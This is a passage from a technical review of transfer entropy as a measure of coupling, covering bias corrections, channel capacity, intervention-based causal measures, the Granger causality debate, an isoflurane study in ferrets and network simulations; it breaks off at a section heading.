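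Rowan and colleagues say that this measure was developed for cases in which a hidden third process drives both signals. It is hard to see how it could help there. Shuffling the source destroys its relation to the target whether that relation comes from a direct link or from a shared driver. The shuffled mean contains neither, and subtracting it leaves both in place. The scalp-recording study gives a sounder reason, namely that the subtraction removes bias due to limited data. (It also mentions non-stationary data, for which a plain shuffle is a poor match.)

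Rowan and colleagues used normalised transfer entropy on a simulated piece of cortex to test whether electrical stimulation would disturb the transfer of a sensory signal between groups of neurons. The values stayed largely unchanged, so they concluded that the stimulation did not interfere. That conclusion is reasonable if the question is about prediction. The result would be weaker evidence that the couplings stayed the same, because stimulation also changes how the source neurons fire, and the normalised ratio depends on that firing.

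### Kirkley's charge for the table of counts

Kirkley's reduced transfer entropy corrects the bias without shuffling, by treating prediction as sending a message. Alice wants to send Bob the target's next states, and Bob already has the pasts. She first sends a table that lists how often each next state follows each past. Then she sends the series itself, which takes fewer bits because Bob has the table. Reduced transfer entropy counts both the reduction in bits for the series and the bits needed to send the table, which ordinary transfer entropy leaves out.

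Bob knows how often each past occurs. If a past occurs n times and there are C possible next states, the number of ways to divide those n occurrences among the next states is

(n + C − 1)! / [n! · (C − 1)!]

Multiplying these numbers over all pasts gives the number of possible tables, and the logarithm of that product is the message length needed to send one. Reduced transfer entropy is the total message length per step when the table uses only the target's past, minus the total per step when it uses both pasts.

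For example, take 100 observations of two binary signals, with histories of one step and every past equally common. With the target's past alone, the table has two rows of 50 observations. Each row can be split between the target's two next values in 51 ways, so the table takes 11.3 bits to describe. Adding the source's past gives four rows of 25, each of which can be split in 26 ways, so the table takes 18.8 bits. The larger table needs 7.5 more bits, or 0.075 bits per step. Reduced transfer entropy is positive only if the source's past shortens the description of the target series by more than that. Kirkley treats a positive value as significant, so the measure needs no surrogate test or p-value threshold.

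Kirkley also gives a normalised version, which lies between −1 and 1. It divides a positive value by the largest value possible for that target, which is the target ceiling (in a form suited to finite counts) minus the extra information needed to describe the table. It divides a negative value by that extra information alone.

To compare this with the standard ratio, T / H(next Y | past Y), Kirkley simulated pairs of binary series. Each target began as repeated copies of one random three-step pattern, each source was a shifted copy of its target, and random shuffles then added noise to both. When noise dominated, the standard ratio should have been close to zero. It was about 0.35 for series of length 100 and about 0.05 for series of length 1,000. The histories were three steps long, so there were 64 possible combinations of pasts, and the short series had only about 100 observations to spread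 over them. In its general form, with a source history of k steps and a target history of l steps, Kirkley's approximation for the bias is

C^l · (C^k − 1) · (C − 1) / (2N) nats

where N is the number of observations. It gives 0.42 bits for the short series and 0.04 bits for the long ones, which is close to what the simulations found.

The choice of method also matters for real data. Kirkley computed transfer entropy between 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong, using hourly records from April 2025. An ordinary permutation test at p < 0.05 found 93 significant links, a stricter threshold corrected for multiple comparisons found 32, and the reduced measure found 20. Nobody knows the true network, so these counts measure only how much the methods disagree.

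Kirkley's correction is useful for comparing short recordings or signals with many states. But it corrects finite-sample bias, which is a separate problem from the source-entropy confound. As the series grows, the number of bits per step needed to describe the table approaches zero. With enough data, the normalised reduced measure therefore gives the three binary sources the same values as before, 0.531, 0.310 and 0.050.

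### Z-scores against surrogates

Another way to use shuffled data is to express the measured transfer entropy in standard deviations of the surrogate values:

z = (measured T − mean of surrogates) / standard deviation of surrogates

The z-score measures how surprising the measured transfer entropy would be if there were no link. It also depends on the amount of data, so a higher z doesn't necessarily mean a stronger link. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012) showed in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* that, for a large number of observations N and no link, 2N times the estimated transfer entropy, in nats, follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom, d, equal the number of extra parameters that the source's past adds to the prediction. If there is a link, the distribution shifts upwards by 2N times the true transfer entropy.

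A chi-squared variable has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. If the surrogates behave like data without a link, the z-score is therefore approximately

z ≈ N · T · √(2/d)

and doubling the length of the recording doubles it. For binary signals with histories of one step, d is 2 and z is simply N times T. The three binary sources score about 3,680, 1,460 and 170 over 10,000 steps, so the confound is fully present. Unequal recordings can even reverse the order. The rarest source scores about 1,720 over 100,000 steps, while the fair coin scores only 368 over 1,000.

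The z-score also depends on the number of source states. For the ten-bit source and a target that copies one bit, d is 2,046. If the nine ignored bits become constant, d falls to 2 and the z-score rises by a factor of 32, although transfer entropy stays at 1 bit.

Liang makes the same complaint about significance tests and illustrates it with two simulated signals that are very weakly coupled, at 0.01 in each direction. Both information flows were significant at the 90% level over 80,000 steps, but only one was significant over the first 40,000. A researcher with the shorter recording might have reported a one-way link between signals that influence each other equally.

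### Channel capacity

Every ratio above starts from the transfer entropy that the source happened to produce with its own mix of states. To remove the confound, an analyst has to separate the target's response to each source state from the frequency of that state, and then apply the same rule for choosing frequencies to every case. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) discusses three choices for measuring the strength of a known causal link. One keeps the observed frequencies, which leaves the confound in place. Another makes all source states equally frequent. The third picks whichever frequencies let the most information through, and the result is the channel capacity:

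C(X→Y) = the maximum of I(X; next Y) over all distributions of X

The maximisation holds the target's response to each source state fixed, so the capacity is 0.531 bits for all three binary sources. This is the only scheme in this section that gives the three sources the same value and also changes with the error rate. If the error rate rose from 10% to 24%, the capacity would fall to about 0.2 bits.

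Equal frequencies would also give 0.531 bits each time, because the target makes both kinds of error equally often. The two choices generally differ. Suppose the target is always 0 after a 0 but follows a 1 only half the time. Equal frequencies then give 0.311 bits, while the capacity is 0.322 bits, which occurs when the source is 1 in 40% of steps. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* argues for the maximum because it follows from axioms, one of which concerns how further processing of a signal affects information. Either choice removes the confound, and equal frequencies are easier to compute.

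When the source is continuous, the analyst must also limit its variance before calculating capacity. Without a limit, capacity in the Gaussian model is infinite, because a large enough signal overcomes any noise. With the limit, coupling and noise variance all set to 1, the capacity is 0.347 nats for all three Gaussian sources. The limit must describe the same physical range for every source, and a variance of 1 no longer does so if one source is recorded in a smaller unit.

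One objection to capacity is that it may not measure the kind of influence a researcher is interested in. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) distinguishes factual influence, which mutual information measures for a simple source and target, from potential influence, which capacity measures. Capacity takes account of source states that rarely or never occur, so a module's capacity could be high because it strongly affects the next module in some extreme state that no ordinary input produces. This is a defect if the researcher wants to know what a module contributes in normal use, but less of a problem if the aim is to find out whether the connection has changed. Using equal frequencies over a chosen range of realistic states would avoid the problem.

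Estimating capacity is difficult in practice because the analyst needs to know how the target responds to every source state. In 1,000 steps, the binary source with the rarest 1s is 1 only about ten times. The target should follow nine of those ten 1s, but it could easily follow eight or ten. Even if the response to 0s is known exactly, the estimated capacity would be 0.40 bits with eight and 0.76 bits with ten, while the true value is 0.53 bits. If the target has a memory, the analyst needs enough observations of every source state combined with every past of the target, and the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of observations.

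A longer recording doesn't help to estimate capacity if a source state never occurs. Suppose the bit that the target copies from the ten-bit source stays at 0 throughout the recording. Transfer entropy is then zero, and so is every ratio with transfer entropy as its numerator. The capacity is still 1 bit, but finding that out requires setting the bit to 1 and observing the target.

Setting the source's state also helps separate the source's effect on the target from other causes of the link between them. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) points out that the target generally behaves differently after an intervention on the source than when the source merely happens to be in the same state. A capacity computed from observed frequencies can therefore describe a link that is partly or wholly due to something else. *Empowerment* (2013) avoids this by defining its channel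 through interventions. The experimenter sets the source to each of its states, records how the target responds, and uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best mix of states. The algorithm starts from any mix and repeatedly gives more weight to the states whose effects differ most from the average. Observed data can replace the interventions only if the analyst can rule out a common cause and any influence of the target on the source.

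## Transfer without drive and drive without transfer

Transfer entropy can be calculated exactly in a system small enough to work out by hand, so limited data and estimation error don't affect the result. Three such systems show that transfer entropy can still be misleading about drive, and that dividing it by an entropy doesn't help.

### A hidden coin

Someone flips a fair coin W at every step. The result reaches X one step later and Y two steps later:

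X(t+1) = W(t)

Y(t+2) = W(t)

The analyst records X and Y but not the coin. Y's next state always equals X's current state, and Y's own past does not help predict it, so transfer entropy is 1 bit from X to Y and zero from Y to X. The target-normalised and source-normalised values from X to Y are both 1, the maximum. Yet setting X to another value does not change Y, because Y gets its value from the coin.

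If X were a fair coin and Y copied it directly, the recordings of X and Y would have exactly the same statistics, and setting X would determine Y. No formula applied to the two recordings can separate these cases, because the data are the same in both.

*Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) likewise warns that, under Granger causality, one signal may appear to cause another when a third process drives both, even though manipulating the first would not change the second. For this reason, Shalizi is unenthusiastic about transfer entropy as a formalisation of causality in his notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, though he adds that Maxim Raginsky's work on causal graphs has made him less sure of this. In a neural network, two modules that read from the same earlier layer could be related in the same way as X and Y.

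### Two signals that copy each other

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example of the opposite failure, drive without transfer. Two signals, X and Y, copy each other at every step. One starts at 0 and the other at 1, so both alternate forever. Each signal's past predicts its next state perfectly, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But X still drives Y, because setting X to the other value would change Y one step later.

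Ay and Polani compare this with two signals that do not affect each other, each inverting its own state at every step. The recordings are again identical and transfer entropy is again zero, but this time neither signal drives the other. Normalising cannot distinguish the two systems either. In both, the target's past leaves no uncertainty about its next state, so the target-normalised ratio is zero divided by zero.

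One could object that perfect copying is a freak case. Janzing and colleagues, in *Quantifying causal influences*, concede that the example is somewhat unfair, since no amount of observation could reveal the copying. They therefore let each copy go wrong with a small probability ε. Y's state from two steps ago now predicts its next state less well than X does, because it has been through two noisy copies instead of one. Transfer entropy becomes

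T(X→Y) = h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε)

where h(q) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Copying error ε | Transfer entropy (bits) | Target-normalised | Information that X alone gives about next Y (bits) | Rise in P(Y = 1) on setting X from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.310 | 0.531 | 0.800 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.424 | 0.919 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.451 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

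As the copying gets more reliable, X controls Y more tightly, but transfer entropy falls towards zero. The target-normalised value rises, as it should, but never exceeds 0.5, even when X determines Y almost completely.

Janzing and colleagues also give a Gaussian version, in which each signal is a slightly shrunken copy of the other plus noise with variance ε². As ε falls, the information that X alone gives about Y grows without limit. It is 1 bit when ε is 1/2 and 10 bits when ε is 1/1024. Transfer entropy stays at about half a bit, because a forecast of Y from its own past has an error variance of roughly 2ε², and adding X's past halves it however small ε is.

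### A bit that needs both inputs

The third system is the earlier two-coin example. Y's next state is X XOR Y (1 if X and Y currently differ, 0 if they agree), and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. In a critique that first appeared in 2015, James and colleagues define information flow from X to Y as information now in Y that comes solely from X's past, and they say this bit does not qualify.

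Their argument depends on the order in which an observer learns the two pasts. Whichever past the observer learns first gives no information about the next state, and the other then supplies the whole bit. The next state holds only 1 bit, so it cannot have come from X alone and also from Y alone. Transfer entropy assigns the bit to X only because it conditions on Y's past first.

James and colleagues restate the problem with partial information decomposition. This framework divides the information two inputs provide about an output into a redundant part that either input provides, a unique part from each, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. Conditioning on Y's past removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part, so transfer entropy is the sum of X's unique part and the synergistic part. Only the unique part would count as flow, but there was no generally accepted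 way to compute it.

Their critique seems right about attribution. It is a weaker objection to reading influence into transfer entropy, at least for this system, because X does drive Y. Setting X to its other value always flips Y's next state, though whether it flips to 0 or to 1 depends on Y's current state. An experimenter who set X many times and averaged the results would see Y at 1 half the time whichever value they chose, and could easily conclude that X had no effect.

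### Conditioning on more signals

The usual remedy is to condition on other signals' pasts as well as the target's. James and colleagues call the result causation entropy. If X influences Z and Z influences Y, it correctly gives zero for a direct link from X to Y. It also gives zero in the hidden coin example, provided that someone records the coin and uses a long enough history. Y's next state is the previous flip, so conditioning on the current flip alone would leave transfer entropy at 1 bit, and including the previous flip reduces it to zero.

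The attribution problem remains in James and colleagues' second example, where X and Y are independent fair coins and a third signal's next state is X XOR Y. Ordinary transfer entropy from either coin to the third signal is zero, so it misses the influence. Conditioning on the other coin gives 1 bit from each, or 2 bits in total for a target that holds only 1 bit. James and colleagues infer that a network diagram with an arrow for each pair of signals cannot represent such a system properly, and suggest hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more signals.

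Conditioning can also hide a real driver. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and a further signal V both copy the same coin flip, and Y then copies X. Knowing V gives X's state, so X adds no further information about Y and the conditional measure is zero, even though setting X would still determine Y. Ay and Polani then change the example so that Y picks its state at random when X and V disagree. X and V never disagree in the recordings, so the data stay the same, but with V held fixed, X has less control over Y than before.

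An analyst therefore needs to know something about the wiring before choosing what to condition on. The problem could be severe in a neural network that computes without noise. The complete activations of an early layer determine the activations of every module computed from them, so conditioning on that layer would reduce transfer from all those modules to zero, including any that drive the target.

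### Measures based on intervention

Ay and Polani's own measure, information flow, uses probabilities from interventions. If do(x) stands for setting X to x, as opposed to finding it there, the measure in its simplest case is

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ]

where the outer sum runs over x and y, and the inner one over x′. The experimenter sets X to each state as often as X normally takes it, and measures how much the setting reveals about Y. Ay and Polani compare this to tracing a river by adding dye. (They add that the comparison is imperfect, since information flows, unlike water, do not add up.) The flow is zero for the hidden coin and for the signals that invert themselves, and 1 bit for mutual copying.

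The experimenter can also hold other signals at set values, and the measured flow may depend on which ones. For the XOR system, the flow from X is zero if the experimenter leaves Y alone and 1 bit if they also set Y's current state. In the example with V, holding V fixed gives a flow of 1 bit for the first version and 0.31 bits for the second, although the two versions produce identical recordings.

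Fixing too many variables can make a measure of causal flow miss a real effect. When two variables copy each other, Ay and Polani report a flow of 1 bit while imposing the target's whole past. But the source copies that past, so imposing all of it also fixes the source, and their formula then gives zero. Imposing only the target's current state gives the 1 bit they intended. Janzing and colleagues raise the general form of this objection and propose a different measure, causal strength.

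Causal strength treats the link from X to Y as a wire. The experimenter cuts the wire and feeds Y's end of it with random values that occur as often as X's real ones but are otherwise unrelated to X. The strength is the relative entropy between the system's behaviour before and after the cut:

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z) ]

Here z stands for Y's other direct causes. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also want it most. Cutting the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it means handing out the same number of doses at random. Causal strength measures how much this random allocation would change the pattern of infections.

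If X is independent of Y's other causes, causal strength equals the conditional mutual information. Otherwise causal strength is at least as large, because conditioning leaves out the information that X shares with those causes. For noisy mutual copying, causal strength is the information that X alone gives about the next Y, so it rises to 1 bit as the errors disappear.

The strengths of individual wires need not add up to their joint strength. In the XOR system, each of the two inputs has a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of only 1 bit. With redundant wires, the individual strengths can add up to less than the joint strength. If three wires carry the same fair bit and the receiver takes a majority vote, cutting any one of them changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero, while all three together have a strength of 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions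 via structure preserving interventions* (2020) concludes that causal strength does not divide a target's behaviour among its causes, and notes that the measure's inventors never intended it to do so.

The table compares these measures with the average causal effect, which is the change in P(next Y = 1) when X is set to 1 instead of 0. The last two rows show binary sources from the earlier model with a 10% copying error.

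| System | Transfer entropy (bits) | Information flow (bits) | Causal strength (bits) | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual copying | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each signal inverts itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR, with Y's current state set for the flow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary source, 1 half the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| Binary source, 1 in a hundredth of steps | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.8 |

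Information flow and causal strength both weight the source's states by how often they occur, so the source-entropy confound affects them just as it affects transfer entropy. For causal strength this is deliberate, since Janzing and colleagues require it to equal the mutual information between X and Y when X is Y's only cause. The average causal effect doesn't depend on the source's distribution in the binary model, and neither does a channel capacity computed from interventions. But the average causal effect misses the XOR link, where X's influence averages out.

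Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, derives a flow from a system's equations and proves that it is zero whenever the target's rule does not depend on the source. If the equations include the coin, the flow from X to Y is therefore zero in the hidden-coin case, but recordings of X and Y alone do not supply those equations. The theorem does not guarantee a nonzero flow when the source does drive the target. Suppose two signals decay at the same rate and have equal noise, and X pushes Y down exactly as strongly as Y pushes X up. Their covariance is then zero, so Liang's formula for linear systems gives zero flow in both directions, although each signal drives the other.

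### Two legitimate quantities

Lizier and Prokopenko do not regard the near-zero transfer in the repeating background of their cellular automaton as an error. The same rule operates everywhere, and information flow is about as strong in the background as in the gliders, the patterns that move across it. Transfer entropy is strong only in the gliders, in the direction they travel, because the cells ahead of a glider have pasts that do not predict its arrival. Transfer entropy is therefore better for finding where new information moves through the automaton, and information flow is better for finding the effect of changing a cell. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) also treats the two as related but not equivalent.

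Lizier and Prokopenko recommend identifying the causal sources first and measuring transfer only from those. In a cellular automaton whose rule allows influence only from adjacent cells, they found positive transfer over one time step from a cell two places away. That cell was only correlated with a real source, and conditioning on the cells in between reduced the transfer to zero.

If nobody can intervene, they suggest conditional transfer entropy as the next best evidence of a causal effect. The history should then contain only those past states of the target that directly affect its next state. A one-step history gave the 0.521 bits mentioned earlier, almost the same as the information flow of 0.523 bits. A long history is better suited to the question about prediction.

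The close agreement comes from one automaton whose wiring they knew, and they point out that the method can fail when important combinations of conditions never occur. For example, a short circuit may start a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. If the records contain no case of the two together without another cause of fire, such as an overturned stove, transfer entropy cannot reveal that the short circuit matters.

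### Should a Granger measure reflect mechanism?

Neuroscientists had a similar argument over Granger causality, which for Gaussian signals equals transfer entropy up to a factor of two. It started with Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, and became public in 2017 when Stokes and Purdon published a critique. They objected that common estimation methods gave large biases or large uncertainties, and that even the exact value did not depend on the receiver's dynamics, including how strongly the receiver responds.

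The linear system from earlier, Y(t+1) = a·Y(t) + c·X(t) + noise, illustrates the second objection. If the source is white and the coupling c and both variances are 1, transfer entropy is half a bit whether the target has no memory (a = 0) or keeps 90% of its value at each step (a = 0.9). Raising X by one unit for a single step raises the first target by one unit for one step. In the second target, the effect fades slowly and adds up to ten units over time. Transfer entropy does not reflect a, even though a helps explain why the second target fluctuates so much.

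In *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) replied that existing software already avoided the estimation problem by fitting one model instead of two. They agreed that the measure ignores the receiver's dynamics, which was already known, but did not consider this a flaw. They argued that Granger causality measures directed information flow, and that researchers who want to find the mechanism should use methods such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit models of a circuit. Those methods can test only a few hypotheses chosen in advance, so they are poorly suited to exploring an unfamiliar system, whereas Granger causality needs few assumptions about how the data arose.

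In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo agreed that there were problems of interpretation and blamed them partly on the word "causality". They too objected that Stokes and Purdon had used an outdated version of the measure.

Stokes and Purdon (2017, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*) conceded that fitting a single model solves the estimation problem. But they maintained their second objection, that neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as an oscillation at a particular frequency, and a measure that omits the dynamics of the oscillating region is of little use for that. They granted that information flow and mechanism are distinct in the abstract, but doubted that researchers would keep them separate when interpreting results.

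Barnett and colleagues better explain what the measure is, but Stokes and Purdon seem right about how people use it. Their worry applies to anyone who interprets transfer entropy between modules as the strength of drive. More recently, *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* compared Granger causality with the known parameters of simulated brain regions and found that the relationship between them often did not hold.

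Stokes and Purdon advise researchers to examine the fitted model as well as the causality value computed from it. Doing so would reveal the difference between the two targets above, because the model includes an estimate of a. It would not reveal the hidden coin, because a linear model fitted to those recordings would predict Y's next state from X with a coefficient of 1 even though X has no effect on Y.

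## Brain recordings and simulations with known coupling

Neuroscientists who record from a brain rarely know the rule that links one area to another, so when transfer entropy between two areas falls, they have to infer the reason from the signals. In their study of anaesthesia, Wollstadt and colleagues tried to test directly, with real recordings, whether a loss of source entropy could explain such a fall.

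### Two explanations for reduced transfer

According to several theories, general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting communication between distant areas of the cortex. The earlier studies that interpreted reduced transfer as weaker connections appeared to support this. Wollstadt and colleagues instead propose that the drug changes activity within each area, which then has less information to send through a connection that still works normally.

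The known pharmacology of isoflurane, the anaesthetic in the study, fits the second explanation better. Isoflurane strengthens inhibition at GABA-A receptors and blocks nicotinic acetylcholine receptors. Long-range connections between cortical areas are thought to depend mainly on AMPA and NMDA receptors, and there is little evidence that isoflurane acts on those.

Wollstadt and colleagues derived two predictions from their explanation. Entropy should fall in the areas that send information, and the area that loses the most entropy should be the source in the direction where transfer falls most. The second prediction is meant to rule out the reverse order of events, in which the connections weaken first and an area might then lose entropy because it receives less input. In that case, the target should lose the most entropy.

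### The ferret recordings

They tested the predictions on two ferrets, recording from the primary visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex at the same time. The signals were local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many neurons near the electrode. They recorded 13 sessions with the animals awake, 11 under 0.5% isoflurane and 21 under 1.0%. In pilot experiments, both concentrations abolished the righting reflex, an animal's tendency to turn itself upright.

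When the ferrets were awake, transfer from prefrontal to visual cortex was significant in both of them under a surrogate test. Transfer in the other direction was significant only in ferret 1. Wollstadt and colleagues suggest that this may be because they recorded in the dark, without visual input.

They estimated every quantity in two ways. One was the KSG nearest-neighbour method, which works on continuous data. The other sorted the signals into twelve bins and used a Bayesian estimator designed to reduce the bias from sampling only a small fraction of the possible states. The table gives p-values from their permutation tests.

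| Effect tested | Ferret 1, nearest-neighbour | Ferret 1, Bayesian | Ferret 2, nearest-neighbour | Ferret 2, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer changes with isoflurane | <0.0001 | 0.055 | <0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| This change differs between the two directions | 0.0052 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| Entropy changes with isoflurane | 0.0010 | 0.018 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| This change differs between the two areas | <0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 0.0053 |
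| Stored information changes with isoflurane | 0.0017 | 0.21 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

The results mostly matched the first prediction. Entropy was lower overall under isoflurane in both animals and with both estimators. The one exception was the visual cortex of ferret 1, where the nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy rose at 0.5% isoflurane before it fell at 1.0%.

The evidence for the second prediction is more mixed. The prefrontal cortex lost more entropy than the visual cortex in both animals, so transfer should have fallen more from prefrontal to visual cortex than in the other direction. With the nearest-neighbour estimator it did so in ferret 1, but the difference was not significant in ferret 2. With the Bayesian estimator it was not significant in either animal. (One passage of the paper does report such a difference for ferret 1, but the p-value of 0.66 and the paper's own discussion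 contradict it.)

Wollstadt and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the transfer values from individual 4.8-second segments of the recordings, more than 15,000 values per animal. In this analysis, the difference between directions was significant in ferret 2 as well. The model let the average level of transfer vary between recordings but not the difference between directions, so it may overstate the certainty of this result.

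They call the match between the two patterns "strong evidence" against the reverse order of events. That seems too strong to me, because the match comes from two areas in two animals. One area had to lose more entropy than the other, so the patterns would match in half of all animals even if they were unrelated.

### Stored information

The recordings also allow a closer look at what kind of entropy the areas lost. Active information storage is the mutual information between a signal's past and its next state:

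A(Y) = H(next Y) − H(next Y | past Y)

Stored information measures how much of a signal's entropy its own past can predict. A fair coin flipped at every step stores nothing, while a lamp that alternates between on and off stores 1 bit. Subtracting stored information from entropy gives the new information that the signal produces at each step.

In the ferrets, entropy fell under isoflurane while stored information rose, so new information must have fallen by more than entropy did. This matters for transfer because the target's past often already contains the predictable part of the source. The source that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 is the extreme case. Higher storage also fits other researchers' observations that brain signals become more uniform and repetitive under anaesthesia.

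The rise in storage is less well supported than the fall in entropy. It was not significant in ferret 1 with the Bayesian estimator, and in that animal's visual cortex the nearest-neighbour estimate fell at 0.5% isoflurane before rising. In *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing*, Pinzuti, Wollstadt and colleagues (2022) later separated storage by frequency in the same two areas of the ferret brain. As isoflurane increased, storage rose in slow fluctuations below 2 Hz but fell in the alpha range, around 10 Hz, so a single figure for storage can hide opposite changes at different frequencies.

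### Transfer across a fixed artificial connection

Researchers cannot hold a connection in a living brain constant while changing the entropy of its source area, so Wollstadt and colleagues built an artificial connection from their recordings. They shuffled segments of the target signal in one waking recording, which destroyed any real transfer. They then added a smoothed, delayed copy of a source signal, scaled by 0.2, to the target. They did this once with a high-entropy source from the waking recording and once with a low-entropy source from a recording at 1.0% isoflurane.

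Both versions of the simulation had the same connection and about the same target entropy, but transfer was significantly lower with the low-entropy source. The scaling factor was chosen so that transfer in the high-entropy version was close to the level in waking animals, which makes the comparison more realistic than one in an arbitrary toy model.

The simulation shows that source signals like those under isoflurane can reduce transfer without any change in coupling. It doesn't show how much of the fall in the living ferrets had this cause. It used only one pair of recordings, which differed in rhythm as well as entropy.

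### Could variance have explained the fall?

Wollstadt and colleagues found that the source's variance, which is much easier to measure than its entropy, explained almost none of the differences in transfer. Variance and transfer were significantly correlated only in some conditions under isoflurane, and even there the median R² was at most 0.015.

They calculated these correlations separately for each concentration, so the low R² values apply only to fluctuations between segments at the same concentration. A change in variance could still have contributed to the fall between waking and anaesthesia.

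Their entropy estimates cannot settle this either. Before estimation, they rescaled the signals to unit variance, and they also based the bins for the Bayesian estimator on each signal's standard deviation. Rescaling leaves the true transfer entropy unchanged but removes the effect of amplitude on the measured entropy. In the Gaussian model, a source that halves its amplitude sends less information over the same connection, but its entropy after rescaling does not change. A loss of amplitude in the prefrontal cortex could therefore have reduced transfer without appearing in the entropy results.

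Wollstadt and colleagues also chose not to divide transfer entropy by an entropy, because their continuous estimators have different and unknown biases, which would make the ratio hard to interpret.

### What the ferrets leave open

The study shows that reduced transfer under isoflurane can reasonably be explained without weaker connections, but it doesn't rule them out. Isoflurane could have lowered entropy in the prefrontal cortex and also weakened its connection to the visual cortex, and both predictions would still have come true.

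To distinguish these possibilities, Wollstadt and colleagues suggest stimulating the neurons that project from one area to the other, electrically or with light, and they expect such experiments to be necessary for a final answer. They also point out that a third area, such as the thalamus, could drive both recording sites, which would produce transfer in the same way as the hidden coin. The anaesthetised animals received the sedative xylazine along with isoflurane, so the comparison with the waking state involves two drugs. The result may not extend to other anaesthetics, since ketamine seems to increase overall transfer, at least in doses too low to cause anaesthesia.

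Several earlier anaesthesia studies compared transfer in the two directions by dividing the difference by the sum. In the ferret data, the sign of this ratio could change with the assumed delay between the areas. Wollstadt and colleagues therefore tried delays of up to 20 milliseconds and kept the one that gave the most transfer in each direction. An analyst who used the same delay for both directions could have identified the wrong area as the main sender.

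### Equal links in unequal networks

In a simulation, the researcher sets the coupling and can check whether transfer entropy follows it. In simple systems it often does. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) simulated a one-way linear link with couplings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its estimates of a generalised form of transfer entropy rose with the coupling and stayed close to zero in the reverse direction.

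Links in a larger network are harder to compare. Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2019), in *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs*, worked out how transfer across one link depends on the network around it. In their model, each node's next value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. For weak links, and leaving out self-connections, shared inputs and indirect paths, their result in nats comes to

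T(X→Y) ≈ ½c² − ¼c⁴ + ½c²·S − ½c²·R

Here c is the weight of the link from X to Y, S is the sum of the squared weights of the source's inputs, and R is the same sum for the target's other inputs. The first two terms depend only on the link. The third term increases transfer when the source has more inputs, because those inputs make the source more variable and so raise its entropy. The fourth reduces transfer when the target has more inputs, because they make any single source's contribution harder to detect.

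The third term is the source-entropy confound in a network. The Gaussian formula from earlier gives a rough idea of its size. In the table below, each additional input is independent noise with variance 1 and has a weight of 0.1.

| Weight of the link | Inputs to the source | Other inputs to the target | Transfer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 0.0060 |
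| 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 0.0041 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 20 | 0.0050 |

The link in the last row is stronger than the link in the second row but has lower transfer entropy. Ranking the two links by transfer entropy would put them in the wrong order, even with unlimited data.

Novelli and colleagues examined the effect in 10,000 networks of 100 nodes each, in which a few nodes, called hubs, had many connections and most had few. Every link had a weight of 0.1. They calculated transfer entropy directly from the model, so the values contained no estimation error. They then grouped the links by the number of inputs to the source and to the target, and averaged transfer entropy within each group. The highest average was about three times the lowest. Transfer entropy from hubs to other nodes was larger than from those nodes to hubs, although the links had the same weight in both directions.

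The arrangement of the links also affects transfer entropy. When weights are positive, a third node that feeds both source and target reinforces the direct link, as does a second path from source to target. Novelli and colleagues tested this on rings of 100 nodes, each taking input from its nearest neighbours. They rewired the links at random while keeping every weight at 0.15 and each node's number of inputs unchanged. Average transfer entropy fell as the rewiring broke up the local clusters.

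How far these results extend beyond linear systems is unclear. When Novelli and colleagues repeated both experiments with nodes that switch between 0 and 1 according to random logical rules, the number of inputs had a similar effect. But the effect of clustering was reversed, and transfer rose with rewiring. An analyst therefore cannot correct for clustering with one general rule.

Conditioning on the rest of the network helps decide which links exist. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (Novelli and Lizier, 2020) compared pairwise transfer entropy with a multivariate version that searches for the smallest set of sources that together predict each target. Most of the tests used linear networks of 100 to 200 nodes with known wiring. The pairwise version failed to limit false links as the recordings grew longer. This makes sense, because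 two nodes without a direct link can have a small but real transfer entropy, which is easier to detect with more data.

The multivariate version recovered the main features of every network when it had enough data. In theory it converges on the true wiring, but only under ideal conditions, including that every node is recorded and the statistics don't change over time. Novelli and Lizier also tried it on a more realistic simulation of 76 regions of the macaque brain, where it did somewhat worse but still better than the pairwise methods. These tests were about finding the right links, which a method can do without ranking their strengths correctly.

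### Strong synapses between saturated regions

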